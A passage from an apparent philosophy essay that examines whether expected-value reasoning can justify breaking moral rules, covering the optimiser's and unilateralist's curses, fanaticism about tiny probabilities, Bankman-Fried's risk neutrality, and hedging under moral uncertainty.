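The same people are therefore wrong 5 per cent of the time overall, but 98 per cent of the time when they favour breaking the rule. When they favour keeping it, they are wrong about once in 19,000 cases. Doctors have the same problem when testing for a rare disease, since even an accurate test produces more false alarms than true ones. A judgement in favour of breaking the rule still raises the chance of benefit from 0.1 per cent to nearly 2 per cent, but that is seldom enough to act on. The misleading leaflet saves five extra lives if it works and loses eight if it is exposed. If it has a 2 per cent chance of working, the fundraiser should expect a net loss of nearly eight lives.

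In the best-known thought experiment used against utilitarianism, a surgeon can kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Chappell (2012), in *Counterexamples to consequentialism*, replies that someone who does a typically disastrous thing is rarely entitled to believe that their case is the exception. A critic can stipulate that the surgeon's plan will work, but a real surgeon would have only their own confidence to go on, and most people who have felt such confidence were mistaken.

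Nobody has measured the figures in this example, and Chappell offers none. When a commenter challenged him to prove by calculation that the fraud at FTX had negative expected value, Chappell answered that the challenge assumed the method he was rejecting, and that people estimate expected value best when they let reliable rules constrain them. That is a fair answer to someone who relies on a single calculation. But how reliable a rule is, and in which circumstances, is a factual question. Without at least a rough answer, nobody can tell how large an apparent benefit would have to be to justify an exception.

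### Searching widely and acting alone

Even someone free of selfishness and wishful thinking will usually be disappointed after comparing many options and picking the one that looks best. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. For example, a fundraiser might be choosing among ten campaigns that would each save ten lives. If the fundraiser's estimates are too high as often as too low, with a standard deviation of three lives, the highest of the ten will be about 14.6 on average. With a hundred such campaigns, it will be about 17.5, although each campaign would still save only ten lives.

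The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average for its kind, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. If the true values of campaigns average ten lives with a standard deviation of one, and estimates are as noisy as before, then only a tenth of any apparent advantage over the average is likely to be real. A campaign that seems to save 20 lives probably saves about 11.

Schemes that break moral rules are especially likely to look better than they are. Their harms, such as lost trust, are hard to see, so estimates of their value are noisy, and noisy estimates are the most likely to rank first by chance. Someone who considers every possible way of raising money, including dishonest ones, will therefore tend to find that a dishonest one looks best. Ruling those schemes out at the start removes many of the options most likely to be overrated.

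A related problem arises when several people can each act without the others' consent. Suppose twenty employees of a charity independently consider publishing a misleading leaflet that would do harm, and each has a 5 per cent chance of judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With a hundred employees it is over 99 per cent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. The person who acts is the one who most overestimates the leaflet's value, and the charity suffers however careful the others were.

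As a movement grows, so does the chance that someone in it will wrongly decide that deception is justified, even if its members are no less sensible than before. This bears on Karnofsky's fear that an unconvinced minority could do a great deal of damage. An employee who knows about this risk has reason to hold back unless most of the others agree, and a shared rule against deception achieves much the same without requiring them to consult each other. Deferring to others also has a drawback, since the lone dissenter is sometimes right, as when an employee exposes wrongdoing that colleagues have agreed to ignore.

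### What happens as the claimed stakes grow

In the example with 100,000 violations, following the calculations brings 95 gains and 4,995 losses. If each gain is the same size as each loss, that is a terrible exchange. But 4,995 divided by 95 is about 53, so once the gain is more than 53 times the loss, a maximiser should break the rule despite expecting to be wrong 98 per cent of the time. Suppose the fundraiser believes that deceiving donors would pay for a vaccine that saves 1,000 lives, and that exposure would still cost eight. The expected gain is about 19 lives and the expected loss is about eight. The break-even point moves with the assumptions, but it never disappears:

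| Violations that are truly beneficial | Error rate | Chance of benefit after a favourable result | Gain needed, as a multiple of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 16% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2% | 53 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 0.4% | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.2% | 526 |

Some effective altruists believe in gains far beyond any of these multiples. *EA should consider explicitly rejecting pure classical total utilitarianism*, a post by a writer using the name freedomandutility, combines two beliefs found in the movement. One is that the future could contain almost unlimited value if humanity survives. The other is that advanced artificial intelligence is likely to cause extinction within 20 to 30 years. If both are true, the gains from reducing the risk far outweigh the ordinary harms of theft, and there is little time for the bad example to spread.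 The post concludes that anyone who accepts both beliefs, and judges acts purely by total wellbeing, must think that stealing money for AI safety research has positive expected value.

Chappell replied that higher stakes only make it more important to choose prudently, because stealing is a bad way to fund a cause. This reply is stronger than it may look, because the value of the future multiplies both the gain and the loss from a theft, and so cancels out. Suppose that a successful theft would raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, and that a theft that backfired would discredit the cause and lower the chance by half a point. The gain is only twice the loss, far short of the 53 times needed. With the same gain, the theft would make sense only if backfiring lowered the chance by less than about a fiftieth of a point.

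The reply works when the violation puts the cause itself at risk. FTX's collapse, for example, deprived the causes it supported of money and damaged their reputation. The reply is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. If a thief could be confident that nobody would ever connect the theft with the cause, the theft would mainly harm the people robbed, and their loss would be no greater if the future were more valuable.

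Chappell could also say that extravagant claims deserve less belief. He argues this way about Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. The larger the promise, he thinks, the smaller the probability we should give it, in proportion. If the chance that a violation is beneficial falls as fast as the claimed gain rises, the expected gain stays constant and never exceeds the loss. The optimiser's curse lends this some support, because large estimates tend to be noisy. If campaigns vary as little as in the earlier example, and an estimate of 1,000 lives has a standard deviation of 300, almost none of the apparent advantage is likely to be real. But that result assumes that the true differences are small, whereas many effective altruists think the best opportunities are vastly better than the rest.

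Chappell regards the stakes of preventing extinction as much more credible than a mugger's promise, so he cannot discount them in the same way. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), he argues that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. He can still believe that the future matters enormously and doubt that theft would protect it. But the same reasoning seems to give the theft a vast expected value if it has a 1 per cent chance of securing a vast future, unless there is a comparable chance that it would wreck that future. Chappell accepts that such chances can cancel out, which brings him back to his first reply. His defence then depends on whether breaking the rule endangers the cause about as much as it might help.

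Chappell also answers that a decent person should not be doing the calculation at all. A prudent driver never considers swerving into oncoming traffic, and in his view a prudent utilitarian generally wouldn't think of violating rights. This habit would protect most people from acting on a false exception, because they would never look for one. But a strict utilitarian can justify the habit only by its results, and the people most impressed by vast stakes are the most likely to reconsider it.

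Chappell accepts that there could be exceptions in extreme cases, such as a ticking bomb, and rightly points out that moderate deontologists accept them too. But the two views reach their exceptions differently. For a moderate deontologist, a right matters in itself, so a small net benefit cannot justify violating it even when the benefit is certain. A prudent utilitarian's caution comes entirely from the chance of error and the harmful side effects, so it weakens as they become more confident in their own judgement.

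That makes overconfident people the hardest test for the view. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he could only guess at the motives of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, whom a jury later convicted of fraud. One possibility was that Bankman-Fried had heard the standard warnings against naive calculation but took them for good public relations, to be repeated to others while he kept calculating in private. If so, explaining the difference between naive and prudent utilitarianism more clearly would not have helped.

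### Rule utilitarianism and self-effacing theories

Someone who follows rules for the sake of results is easily confused with a rule utilitarian, but the two differ on what makes an act right. For a rule utilitarian, an act is right if it conforms to the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. Chappell regards this as barely consequentialist, since those rules might do good only in a world quite unlike this one. If everyone in rich countries gave 1 per cent of their income to the poor, that might be enough, so a rule of giving 1 per cent could be ideal. But most people give less, so someone who stops at 1 per cent leaves needs unmet that they could have met. A prudent utilitarian would ask what giving more would achieve now.

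Chappell distinguishes four alternatives to naive utilitarianism, which differ in what a person believes and how they choose:

| View | What the person thinks makes an act right | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Naive utilitarian | Its results | By rough calculation |
| Prudent utilitarian | Its results | By reliable rules, as a means to better results |
| Railton's sophisticated utilitarian | Its results | By whatever motives and reasoning they expect to work best |
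| Self-effacing utilitarian | Something else, having given up utilitarianism because believing it did harm | By their new theory |
| Rule utilitarian | Its conformity to ideal rules | By those rules |

A theory is self-effacing if it implies that people should not believe it. Bernard Williams predicted in 1973 that utilitarians would eventually conclude that the world would be happier if nobody believed utilitarianism. That conclusion would be awkward for them, but it would not prove them wrong. Ord imagines someone who can read your brain and will cause terrible suffering if you decide by a particular method. You ought to stop using that method, whatever it is, but the threat would not be evidence about which acts are right. Whether believers should also hide the theory from others is a separate question about honesty.

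Chappell accepts that utilitarianism could be self-effacing, meaning that believing it could lead to worse outcomes by its own standard, but he sees no good evidence that it is. He argues that most people who think it is self-effacing have noticed that naive utilitarianism does harm and blamed the theory itself. A prudent utilitarian can keep believing the theory without consulting it very often.

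Williams doubted that people can stably pursue good results by following rules, because they have to keep watching for exceptions, and doing that makes someone a worse friend. Pettit answers that people can act from friendship or respect by default and reconsider only when something raises a red flag. Someone can help a friend move house without checking for red flags, but a request to help conceal a serious crime would raise one. This answer works for cases where loyalty would lead to serious wrongdoing, but it is less reassuring where honesty would mean giving up an enormous apparent benefit. The person might treat the benefit itself as a red flag, and so set honesty aside and calculate just when calculation is most likely to mislead them.

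### Whether criticising maximisation does harm

Chappell preferred to give people practical reasons to cooperate rather than criticise the goal, partly out of honesty. He believes that the principles of utilitarianism are correct even though people misapply them. He also feared that criticising maximisation would reinforce worse views. Many people already think they may ignore distant strangers whom they could easily save, and telling them that trying to do the most good is dangerous gives them another excuse. Chappell thinks that encouraging more people to think in a utilitarian way would, on average, do a lot of good. He has even argued that non-consequentialism may be the self-effacing theory, because its supporters might have reason to want people to believe something else.

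Critics may also create the danger they warn about. Some thoughtful people will find utilitarianism convincing whatever its critics say. If those people keep hearing that it permits fraud whenever the expected benefits outweigh the harms, a few may believe this and act on it.

Karnofsky could accept all of this about the average person and still disagree. Suppose a thousand people take up utilitarian ideas and each saves five more lives than they otherwise would, for a total of 5,000. If one of them becomes a naive maximiser with a large fortune and does harm equivalent to losing 6,000 lives, the world is worse off even though the other 999 behaved well. Chappell expects the ordinary benefits to outweigh the rare disasters, and Karnofsky is less sure. Neither gives figures for how often people who adopt the goal misuse it, or for how many lives people fail to save because they never adopted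 it.

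## The case for accepting extreme conclusions

Reliable rules keep a maximiser from most extreme acts, because they allow for errors in real calculations. They don't help with a thought experiment that fixes every probability and value in advance. Some philosophers hold that in such cases people should accept whatever a sound argument implies, however extreme it looks. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject at least one premise, and sometimes rejecting any of them is harder than accepting the conclusion. The most developed argument of this kind concerns tiny chances of enormous goods.

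### Dyson's Wager

Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), imagines a donor with $2,000. One charity would spend it on mosquito nets and certainly prevent one death. The other studies how to run computations on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, there is a minute chance that donating to this research would lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Under expected value theory, the research is the better choice even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and even if the nets would save a billion people.

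Wilkinson agrees that the research is the better option. His argument rests on a claim he calls Fanaticism, which concerns only finite amounts of value. It holds that for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance ε of V, with nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain. "Fanaticism" is a technical term here and does not imply zeal or hatred.

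If ε is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and v is one life, expected value theory says the gamble is better only if V is more than 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Fanaticism requires only that some V is large enough, so a person who dislikes risk could demand a much bigger prize and still accept Fanaticism.

The question matters in practice to people who hope to influence the far future. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes Nick Bostrom's estimate that an interstellar civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives. If that is right, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10⁴⁰ would be worth a trillion lives in expectation, although it would almost certainly make no difference.

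Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings are a reason to distrust quick reactions, but they do not show that someone who has thought carefully about a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and still prefers the nets, has made a mistake.

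Bradley Monton objects that gains and losses average out only over many repetitions, and each of us lives once. Wilkinson accepts that this may matter when people gamble with their own lives, but replies that so many agents make moral decisions that even very unlikely gambles will succeed for somebody. At odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, however, Earth will never have enough agents. The reply works only if the universe contains vastly more of them, which Wilkinson considers plausible.

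### A chain of attractive trades

Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025), retells a story by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. The devil offers a woman with one year to live a 99.9 per cent chance of ten happy years, with immediate death otherwise. She accepts. He then offers ten times as many years for a 0.1 per cent cut in her chance of getting them, and keeps repeating the offer.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if she wins | Chance of winning |
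|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 6,904 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁴ | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent by itself, but a woman who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die at once. If she had stopped after ten, she would have had a 99 per cent chance of living for ten billion years.

The argument assumes that a big enough increase in the prize can always make up for some slight proportional drop in the chance of winning it. It also assumes transitivity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Together these assumptions imply that the last gamble in the chain is better than the certain year she started with. Anyone who rejects this conclusion but accepts transitivity must say that at some point no prize, however large, could justify even a slightly lower chance. Wilkinson concedes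 that this may seem a minor drawback if it avoids fanaticism, so he relies more on other arguments.

### When ancient Egypt affects the answer

A common way to refuse the later trades is to give outcomes a utility that rises with their value but never exceeds a fixed limit. Suppose the utility of an outcome is T/(T + 1,000), where T is all the good that ever exists, past and future, so utility stays below 1 however large T becomes. A government can choose between a safe policy that adds 100 units of good and a risky one with an even chance of adding 220 or nothing.

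| Good that existed in the past | Utility of the safe policy | Expected utility of the risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0909 | 0.0902 |
| 9,000 | 0.90099 | 0.90108 |

The safe policy is better if the past contained no good, and the risky one is better if the past contained 9,000 units of good. So before choosing, the government would have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived, although neither policy can affect them. Philosophers had already raised this objection to the view that we should maximise average wellbeing, and Wilkinson thinks it is just as damaging here.

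Some theories avoid fanaticism without letting known facts about the past change a ranking. Wilkinson argues that even these theories let uncertainty about remote events change it. Kosonen gives a simpler version of the argument, with a distant planet in place of Egypt. Suppose you can save one life for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of saving eleven. The planet will have no happy inhabitants if your gamble would succeed. Otherwise it will have between one and ten, with a 9 per cent chance of each number. Adding the lives in both places gives these totals:

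| Total happy lives | Chance if you play safe | Chance if you gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

Gambling only moves one percentage point of probability from a total of one life to a total of eleven. According to stochastic dominance, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. The gamble is therefore better when we count the planet. If a planet you cannot affect should make no difference to your choice, the gamble must also be better when we ignore it. The same construction works for a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000,001 lives, and for chances as small as you like, so it leads to fanaticism.

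Wilkinson's own version relies on a particular pattern of uncertainty about the distant events, in which extremely good and extremely bad possibilities keep a substantial probability. It does not link the gamble to those events. He adds a case about the Indus Valley civilisation, whose history is less well known than Egypt's. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer the gamble while unsure how well life there went, even though they know they would stop preferring it whatever archaeologists discovered. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

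### Contradictions among the premises

The planet argument relies on the principle that remote prospects unaffected by our choices should never change how we rank our options. Russell (2021) shows in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that this principle, in its fully general form, contradicts stochastic dominance if all that matters is the number of happy lives.

The proof uses the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and creates two happy lives if that happens on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. The expected number of lives is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2024), gives a short version of the contradiction. In this version, someone first tosses another coin. Option H is to play the game only if this coin lands heads, and option T is to play it only if the coin lands tails,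 so the two are equally good. Wilkinson then supposes that a distant planet will receive exactly what H would produce.

| Total happy lives | Chance if we choose H | Chance if we choose T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The remaining rows continue this way, with equal chances in both columns. T is now better, because it replaces a half chance of nothing with a half chance of two lives. The planet has changed the ranking of two equally good options. We could avoid the contradiction by applying the principle only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, as in Kosonen's example. But Russell asks why anyone should accept it for those gambles alone, when the intuition behind it doesn't depend on the number of outcomes.

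He also found a problem with the Indus Valley case. The case relies on the rule that if you would judge one option no better than another whatever you learned, you should not judge it better now. Fanaticism violates this rule, because it implies that some gambles, like the St Petersburg game, are better than every outcome they could produce. Kosonen describes how a trader could exploit a fanatic who owns a slightly improved version of the game. However many lives the game produces, the fanatic would pay $100 to swap the result for a fresh St Petersburg game. Foreseeing this, the fanatic pays $50 beforehand to rule out the swap, and so pays to keep a game they could have kept for free.

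Russell does not conclude that fanaticism is false. He thinks every consistent view in this area is very strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them.

Wilkinson's 2024 reply narrows the principle to remote events that are statistically independent of our options. This excludes the planet in the table, because what happens there depends on the same coin. He defends the narrower principle by pointing out that if we learned how Egypt fared, we would face the same two options with the same amount added to every outcome. If one option is better whatever we would learn, he argues, it is better now. The narrower principle seems to avoid the contradiction, but together with stochastic dominance it implies almost everything that expected value theory does, including at ordinary odds. People who accept it must give up nearly all caution about gambling with moral value.

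### Doubling the world or losing it

Bankman-Fried defended this kind of neutrality about risk ten months before FTX collapsed. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a follower of Bentham should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49 per cent chance of everything disappearing, and asked whether he would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

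Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the new Earth would be a real addition, not a place humans might have settled anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know the odds. Setting those doubts aside, he was willing to consider "the pure hypothetical". When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". He did not object to playing repeatedly, though he never said how many rounds he would play or that he would take such a bet in real life. When Cowen asked which implications of his view he could not accept, he declined to name a limit.

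Each bet multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. The chance that anything survives falls much faster than expected value rises:

| Bets | Chance that anything is left | Worlds if every bet succeeds | Expected number of worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | About 6 in 10³⁰ | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.24 |

After ten bets, expected value is up 22 per cent, but all of it comes from a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 worlds. Winning ten bets in a row is a long shot even though each has a 51 per cent chance of success, just as the devil's reasonable offers add up to an almost certain death.

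Bankman-Fried's answer is correct for any fixed number of bets, but it fails for a player who never stops, because the chance of survival shrinks towards zero and there is no final round in which to enjoy the winnings. Expected value theory provides no stopping point, since one more bet always has a higher expected value.

A player with the capped utility function above would refuse to bet a world worth 1,000 units, because refusing has a utility of 0.5 and betting has an expected utility of 0.34. But the same player would bet a world worth 10 units, because the expected utility of betting is then 0.0100 and the utility of refusing is 0.0099. Wilkinson objects that multiplying all the values by the same number should not change which option is better. An opponent of fanaticism can avoid this result, but must then accept that there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, such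 that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial benefit at the higher one.

### What it costs to refuse

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that a ceiling on utility would also make the value of an extra happy life depend on how many others exist. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that if the value of the world is the sum of the value in people's lives, theories with a ceiling sometimes prescribe gambles that are better for no one and worse for some. *Evaluating the Infinite* avoids a ceiling by giving games like St Petersburg infinite values of different sizes, so that a half chance of playing is worth half as much as playing for certain. However, this requires giving up or rewriting a standard axiom of expected utility theory.

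A ceiling on utility does not always prevent extreme choices either. Tarsney observes that most real decisions involve a small change to a moderate probability, as when one vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning. Suppose humanity has a 99.99 per cent chance of a future worth 1,000,000 units, and will otherwise die out with a total of 1,000. We can add 10 units whatever happens, or cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. By expected value, adding the 10 units is better, because the cut is worth only about one unit. Under a capped utility function, the cut is better, because the likely future is already near the ceiling, where 10 more units add almost no utility.

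Other philosophers propose ignoring very small probabilities. The problem with a fixed cut-off is that we can describe any situation in enough detail that every outcome falls below it. Small risks also add up. Someone who takes a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster 100,000 times, ignoring it each time, has a 63 per cent chance of disaster. A more careful version ignores only the best and worst 0.01 per cent of what might happen. But this doesn't change how we assess an action that lowers the chance of extinction from 50 per cent to very slightly less.

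Tarsney then considers a rule strong enough to cover such cases. Suppose a person always prefers one certain extra unit of good to a 1-percentage-point increase in the chance of a better outcome, however much better that outcome is. They start with 101 units guaranteed. There are 100 equally likely possibilities, and a trader offers to add one unit in all of them and take away 101 in one. The trader then repeats the offer for each of the other possibilities in turn. The person prefers each trade to what they have, so they accept all 100. They have then gained 100 units and lost 101 in every possibility, which leaves them with 100 guaranteed, one fewer than they started with.

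### Permitting the gamble without requiring it

Tarsney infers that we should not be required to refuse every gamble of this kind. He favours a middle view on which rationality does not require us to accept them either, and a person may have no preference between a sure good and a minute chance of a vast one. The donor in Dyson's Wager could then rationally choose either the nets or the research.

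Such a person can avoid the trader's trap by treating earlier choices as commitments. They may accept 99 trades, but by then they have ranked their current position at least as high as the original 101 units, so they must refuse the last trade, which would leave them with a guaranteed 100.

However, the view gives little guidance where people most want it. For example, it permits a foundation choosing between malaria nets and a minute reduction in extinction risk to fund either. Tarsney does not try to refute the arguments for fanaticism, and his only reason for resisting it is that it is counterintuitive. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, sets out the arguments on both sides as they apply to moral decisions. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that even people who are unsure which view of risk is right should act as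 fanaticism recommends.

### Why a better gamble may still be wrong

Fanaticism is a claim about which gambles are better, and does not by itself imply that people may do whatever it takes to bring about the better one. The donor in Dyson's Wager who funds the research lets someone die but kills nobody, and the $2,000 is theirs to give. If they could fund the research only by stealing the money from the bednet charity, a person who accepts a side constraint against theft could agree that stealing would make the world better in expectation and still think it wrong.

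To justify the theft, a fanatic needs the further premise that an act is permissible whenever it has the best expected results. Maximising consequentialists accept that premise, but people who believe in side constraints reject it. The fanatic must also show that stealing has the best expected results, which is doubtful if, as Chappell argues, theft is a bad way to fund a cause.

Cowen's game raises this issue more directly than Dyson's Wager, because each round exposes everyone on Earth to a 49 per cent chance of death without their consent. A constraint against risking other people's lives would forbid even the first bet. Someone can be risk neutral about welfare and still accept such a constraint, so risk neutrality alone cannot justify Bankman-Fried's fraud.

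Constraints that give way to prevent a catastrophe offer less protection than absolute ones. If a constraint yields once the expected benefit is large enough, a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of a sufficiently enormous good will override it. A moderate deontologist could require the catastrophe to be reasonably likely before the constraint yields. They would then have to say how likely, and explain why many small risks that together make a catastrophe probable should not count.

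## Hedging between moral theories

Someone who is unsure whether there are moral constraints on maximising the good has to act while giving some credence to conflicting theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that such a person should hedge, taking into account both their confidence in each theory and how much is at stake if it is true.

Ord used an extreme case to explain the appeal of hedging in his conversation with 80,000 Hours. For a utilitarian, killing a million people to save a million and one is like saving one life, but under every other theory it is wrong. Anyone with doubts about utilitarianism would be risking a monstrous wrong for a small gain. Ord used to feel that if he found the theory convincing, he had to accept such conclusions, and he was relieved to realise that he did not.

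Hedging could also help when the prudent utilitarian's defence weakens, as it does when people become more confident in their own calculations. As Chappell noted in a comment on Karnofsky's essay, moral uncertainty is a reason for restraint even when someone is sure that breaking a rule would do the most good. Koehler thought that confusion about the good might protect effective altruists by making them hedge, and compared this to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's strategy of making artificial intelligence safe by making it unsure of its goals.

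### Weighing theories by confidence

An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the moral reasons to choose it if that theory is true. Its expected choiceworthiness is its average choiceworthiness across theories, weighted by one's confidence in each. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that people should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness whenever they can compare choiceworthiness across theories.

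Suppose the fundraiser is 80 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 20 per cent confident in a theory that forbids lying. They could tell a lie that nobody will ever discover. Telling the truth scores zero on both theories. The lie scores one point on utilitarianism for each life it saves, and −10 on the other theory no matter how many it saves.

| Lives the lie would save | Calculation | Expected choiceworthiness of lying |
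|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 | −1.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 | +2 |
| 100 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 | +78 |

The fundraiser should not lie to save one life, despite being 80 per cent sure that lying would be right, but should lie to save 100. The break-even point is 2.5 lives, so hedging would not stop them from printing the misleading leaflet if it were certain to save five extra lives. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives a case with lower stakes, in which a lie would only avoid trivial social awkwardness. For someone with two thirds of their confidence in utilitarianism and one third in Kant's ethics, telling the truth scores 4 and lying scores −32 on his illustrative numbers.

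This rule treats doubt about morality like doubt about facts. One objection is that moral truths could not have been otherwise, so it makes no sense to speak of the chance that utilitarianism is true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply with an example from mathematics. The thousandth decimal digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but someone who has not worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is a 7.

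Hedging can also recommend an option that no theory ranks first. In one of the book's cases, Susan must choose between three options and is evenly split on whether chimpanzee welfare matters. The first option is permissible if it does not matter and extremely wrong if it does. The second is the reverse. The third is slightly wrong either way, and she should choose it. Similarly, Jill, the doctor in the first section, prescribes a drug that she knows is not the best.

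### Where the numbers come from

The verdict on the lie depends heavily on the figure of −10, which in effect makes a lie as bad as ten deaths. Neither theory supplies this figure. If the levels of confidence stay the same, the break-even number of lives is a quarter of the size of the figure chosen. If the lie scores −100, it takes 25 lives to justify it, and if it scores −1, a single life is more than enough. If the lie is infinitely bad, no finite number of lives can justify it.

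MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose that many moral theories share a scale of importance that does not belong to any one of them. A shared scale makes comparisons between theories meaningful, but it doesn't establish how much importance each theory assigns to a given choice. It also has the awkward consequence that, for every theory, there is another that gives the same verdicts for the same reasons but on which everything is 1,000 times as important.

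Suppose the fundraiser moves one percentage point of confidence from the theory against lying to a version that is 1,000 times stronger. The lie that saves 100 lives now scores 80 − 1.9 − 100 = −21.9, so they should tell the truth. If they also move one point from utilitarianism to a version 1,000 times stronger, the score rises to about +977 and they should lie after all. Only their confidence in the two inflated theories has changed, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could bear on that.

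Common-sense morality is especially hard to weigh against other theories. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay doubted that anyone could give it weight, citing an argument of MacAskill's that deontology leads to paralysis. Whenever people leave the house they alter the flow of traffic, which will foreseeably lead to someone's death, so a strict rule against causing death would keep everyone indoors. Another reader answered that most people live by common-sense morality without being paralysed. A third thought this was only because hardly anyone has a coherent version of it. If so, the fundraiser has 20 per cent confidence in a theory that hardly anyone has fully worked out.

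Another commenter suggested avoiding rival theories by building many goods into one target, for example by multiplying the square roots of their quantities. With 25 units each of happiness and honesty, the score is 25. With 100 units of happiness and no honesty, it is zero, so neither good can completely replace the other. But a million units of happiness and a hundredth of a unit of honesty score 100, so a large enough gain in happiness can still justify giving up nearly all honesty.

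### When a barely credible theory takes over

Now suppose the fundraiser has 0.1 per cent confidence in a third theory, on which a million units are at stake in any lie. The theory contributes 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units to the calculation, far more than either the −1.2 or the +78. If it forbids lying, the fundraiser must let 100 people die. If it requires lying, they must lie even if doing so saves only one person or has no benefit. The other two theories no longer affect the decision, although the fundraiser has 99.9 per cent confidence in them combined.

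Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism, because it has the same structure as the tiny chances of vast goods in the previous section. It also complicates Koehler's suggestion that confusion about the good makes maximisers safer. Someone certain of an ordinary theory would ignore the million units, but someone who slightly doubts it and follows expected choiceworthiness must act on them. Doubt restrains this person only while the stakes are roughly equal on every theory they take seriously.

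Infinite stakes create a worse problem. Many people should give some credence to a theory on which an option is infinitely good and some to another on which the same option is infinitely bad. The option's expected choiceworthiness is then undefined, and if this is true of every option, the rule gives no recommendation. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord admit that their rule fails unless someone solves this problem. They expect any solution to fanaticism under factual uncertainty to work under moral uncertainty too, and conclude that the problem does not look unsolvable.

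### Why borrowed solutions may not work

Baker examines solutions that people who hedge between moral theories might borrow. One is a ceiling on value, so that no stakes can be astronomical. A person can accept a ceiling for their own theory, but hedging also takes account of theories they think are probably false. A theory on which every extra happy life adds the same amount of value has no ceiling, and it can dominate the calculation if the person gives it any credence. Insisting that all credible theories have ceilings would require certainty that value is limited, which is one of the things in dispute.

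Another option is to leave the theories unchanged and compress their scores afterwards, as a person who dislikes risk might. Baker imagines someone who is 99.999 per cent confident in a moderate theory, on which one option scores 10 and another 5. The rest of their confidence goes to a fanatical theory, on which the first option scores 5 and the second a million. The expected scores are about 10 and 15, so the second option, which the fanatical theory favours, ranks higher. If a formula compresses every score into the range from −100 to 100, the expected scores become about 9.97 and 5, and the first option ranks higher.

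Baker considers this plausible but raises two objections. The first is that compression hides large differences near the ceiling. Suppose one theory, held with 49 per cent confidence, puts 100,000 units at stake, and another, held with 51 per cent, puts 10,000 at stake. The first theory should surely prevail, but after compression both stakes are close to 100, so the second theory prevails by 51 to 49. The second objection is that a different formula would fix this case but fail in others.

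He also asks why someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should be certain that compression is right. If they give some credence to plain expected choiceworthiness instead, the fanatical option matters enormously by that rule's standards, and it could again take over the decision through their uncertainty about which rule to use. Baker leaves open the reply that people should follow the correct decision theory whether or not they know what it is.

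A third borrowed solution is to ignore theories that we know to be false. This may deal with a mugger who claims magical powers, but Baker doubts that it works for moral theories. He thinks it would be overconfident to claim to know that no act is absolutely forbidden, or that longtermism is false. The inflated versions of ordinary theories are also hard to rule out, because they give the same verdicts and explanations as the originals.

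### Giving every theory an equal say

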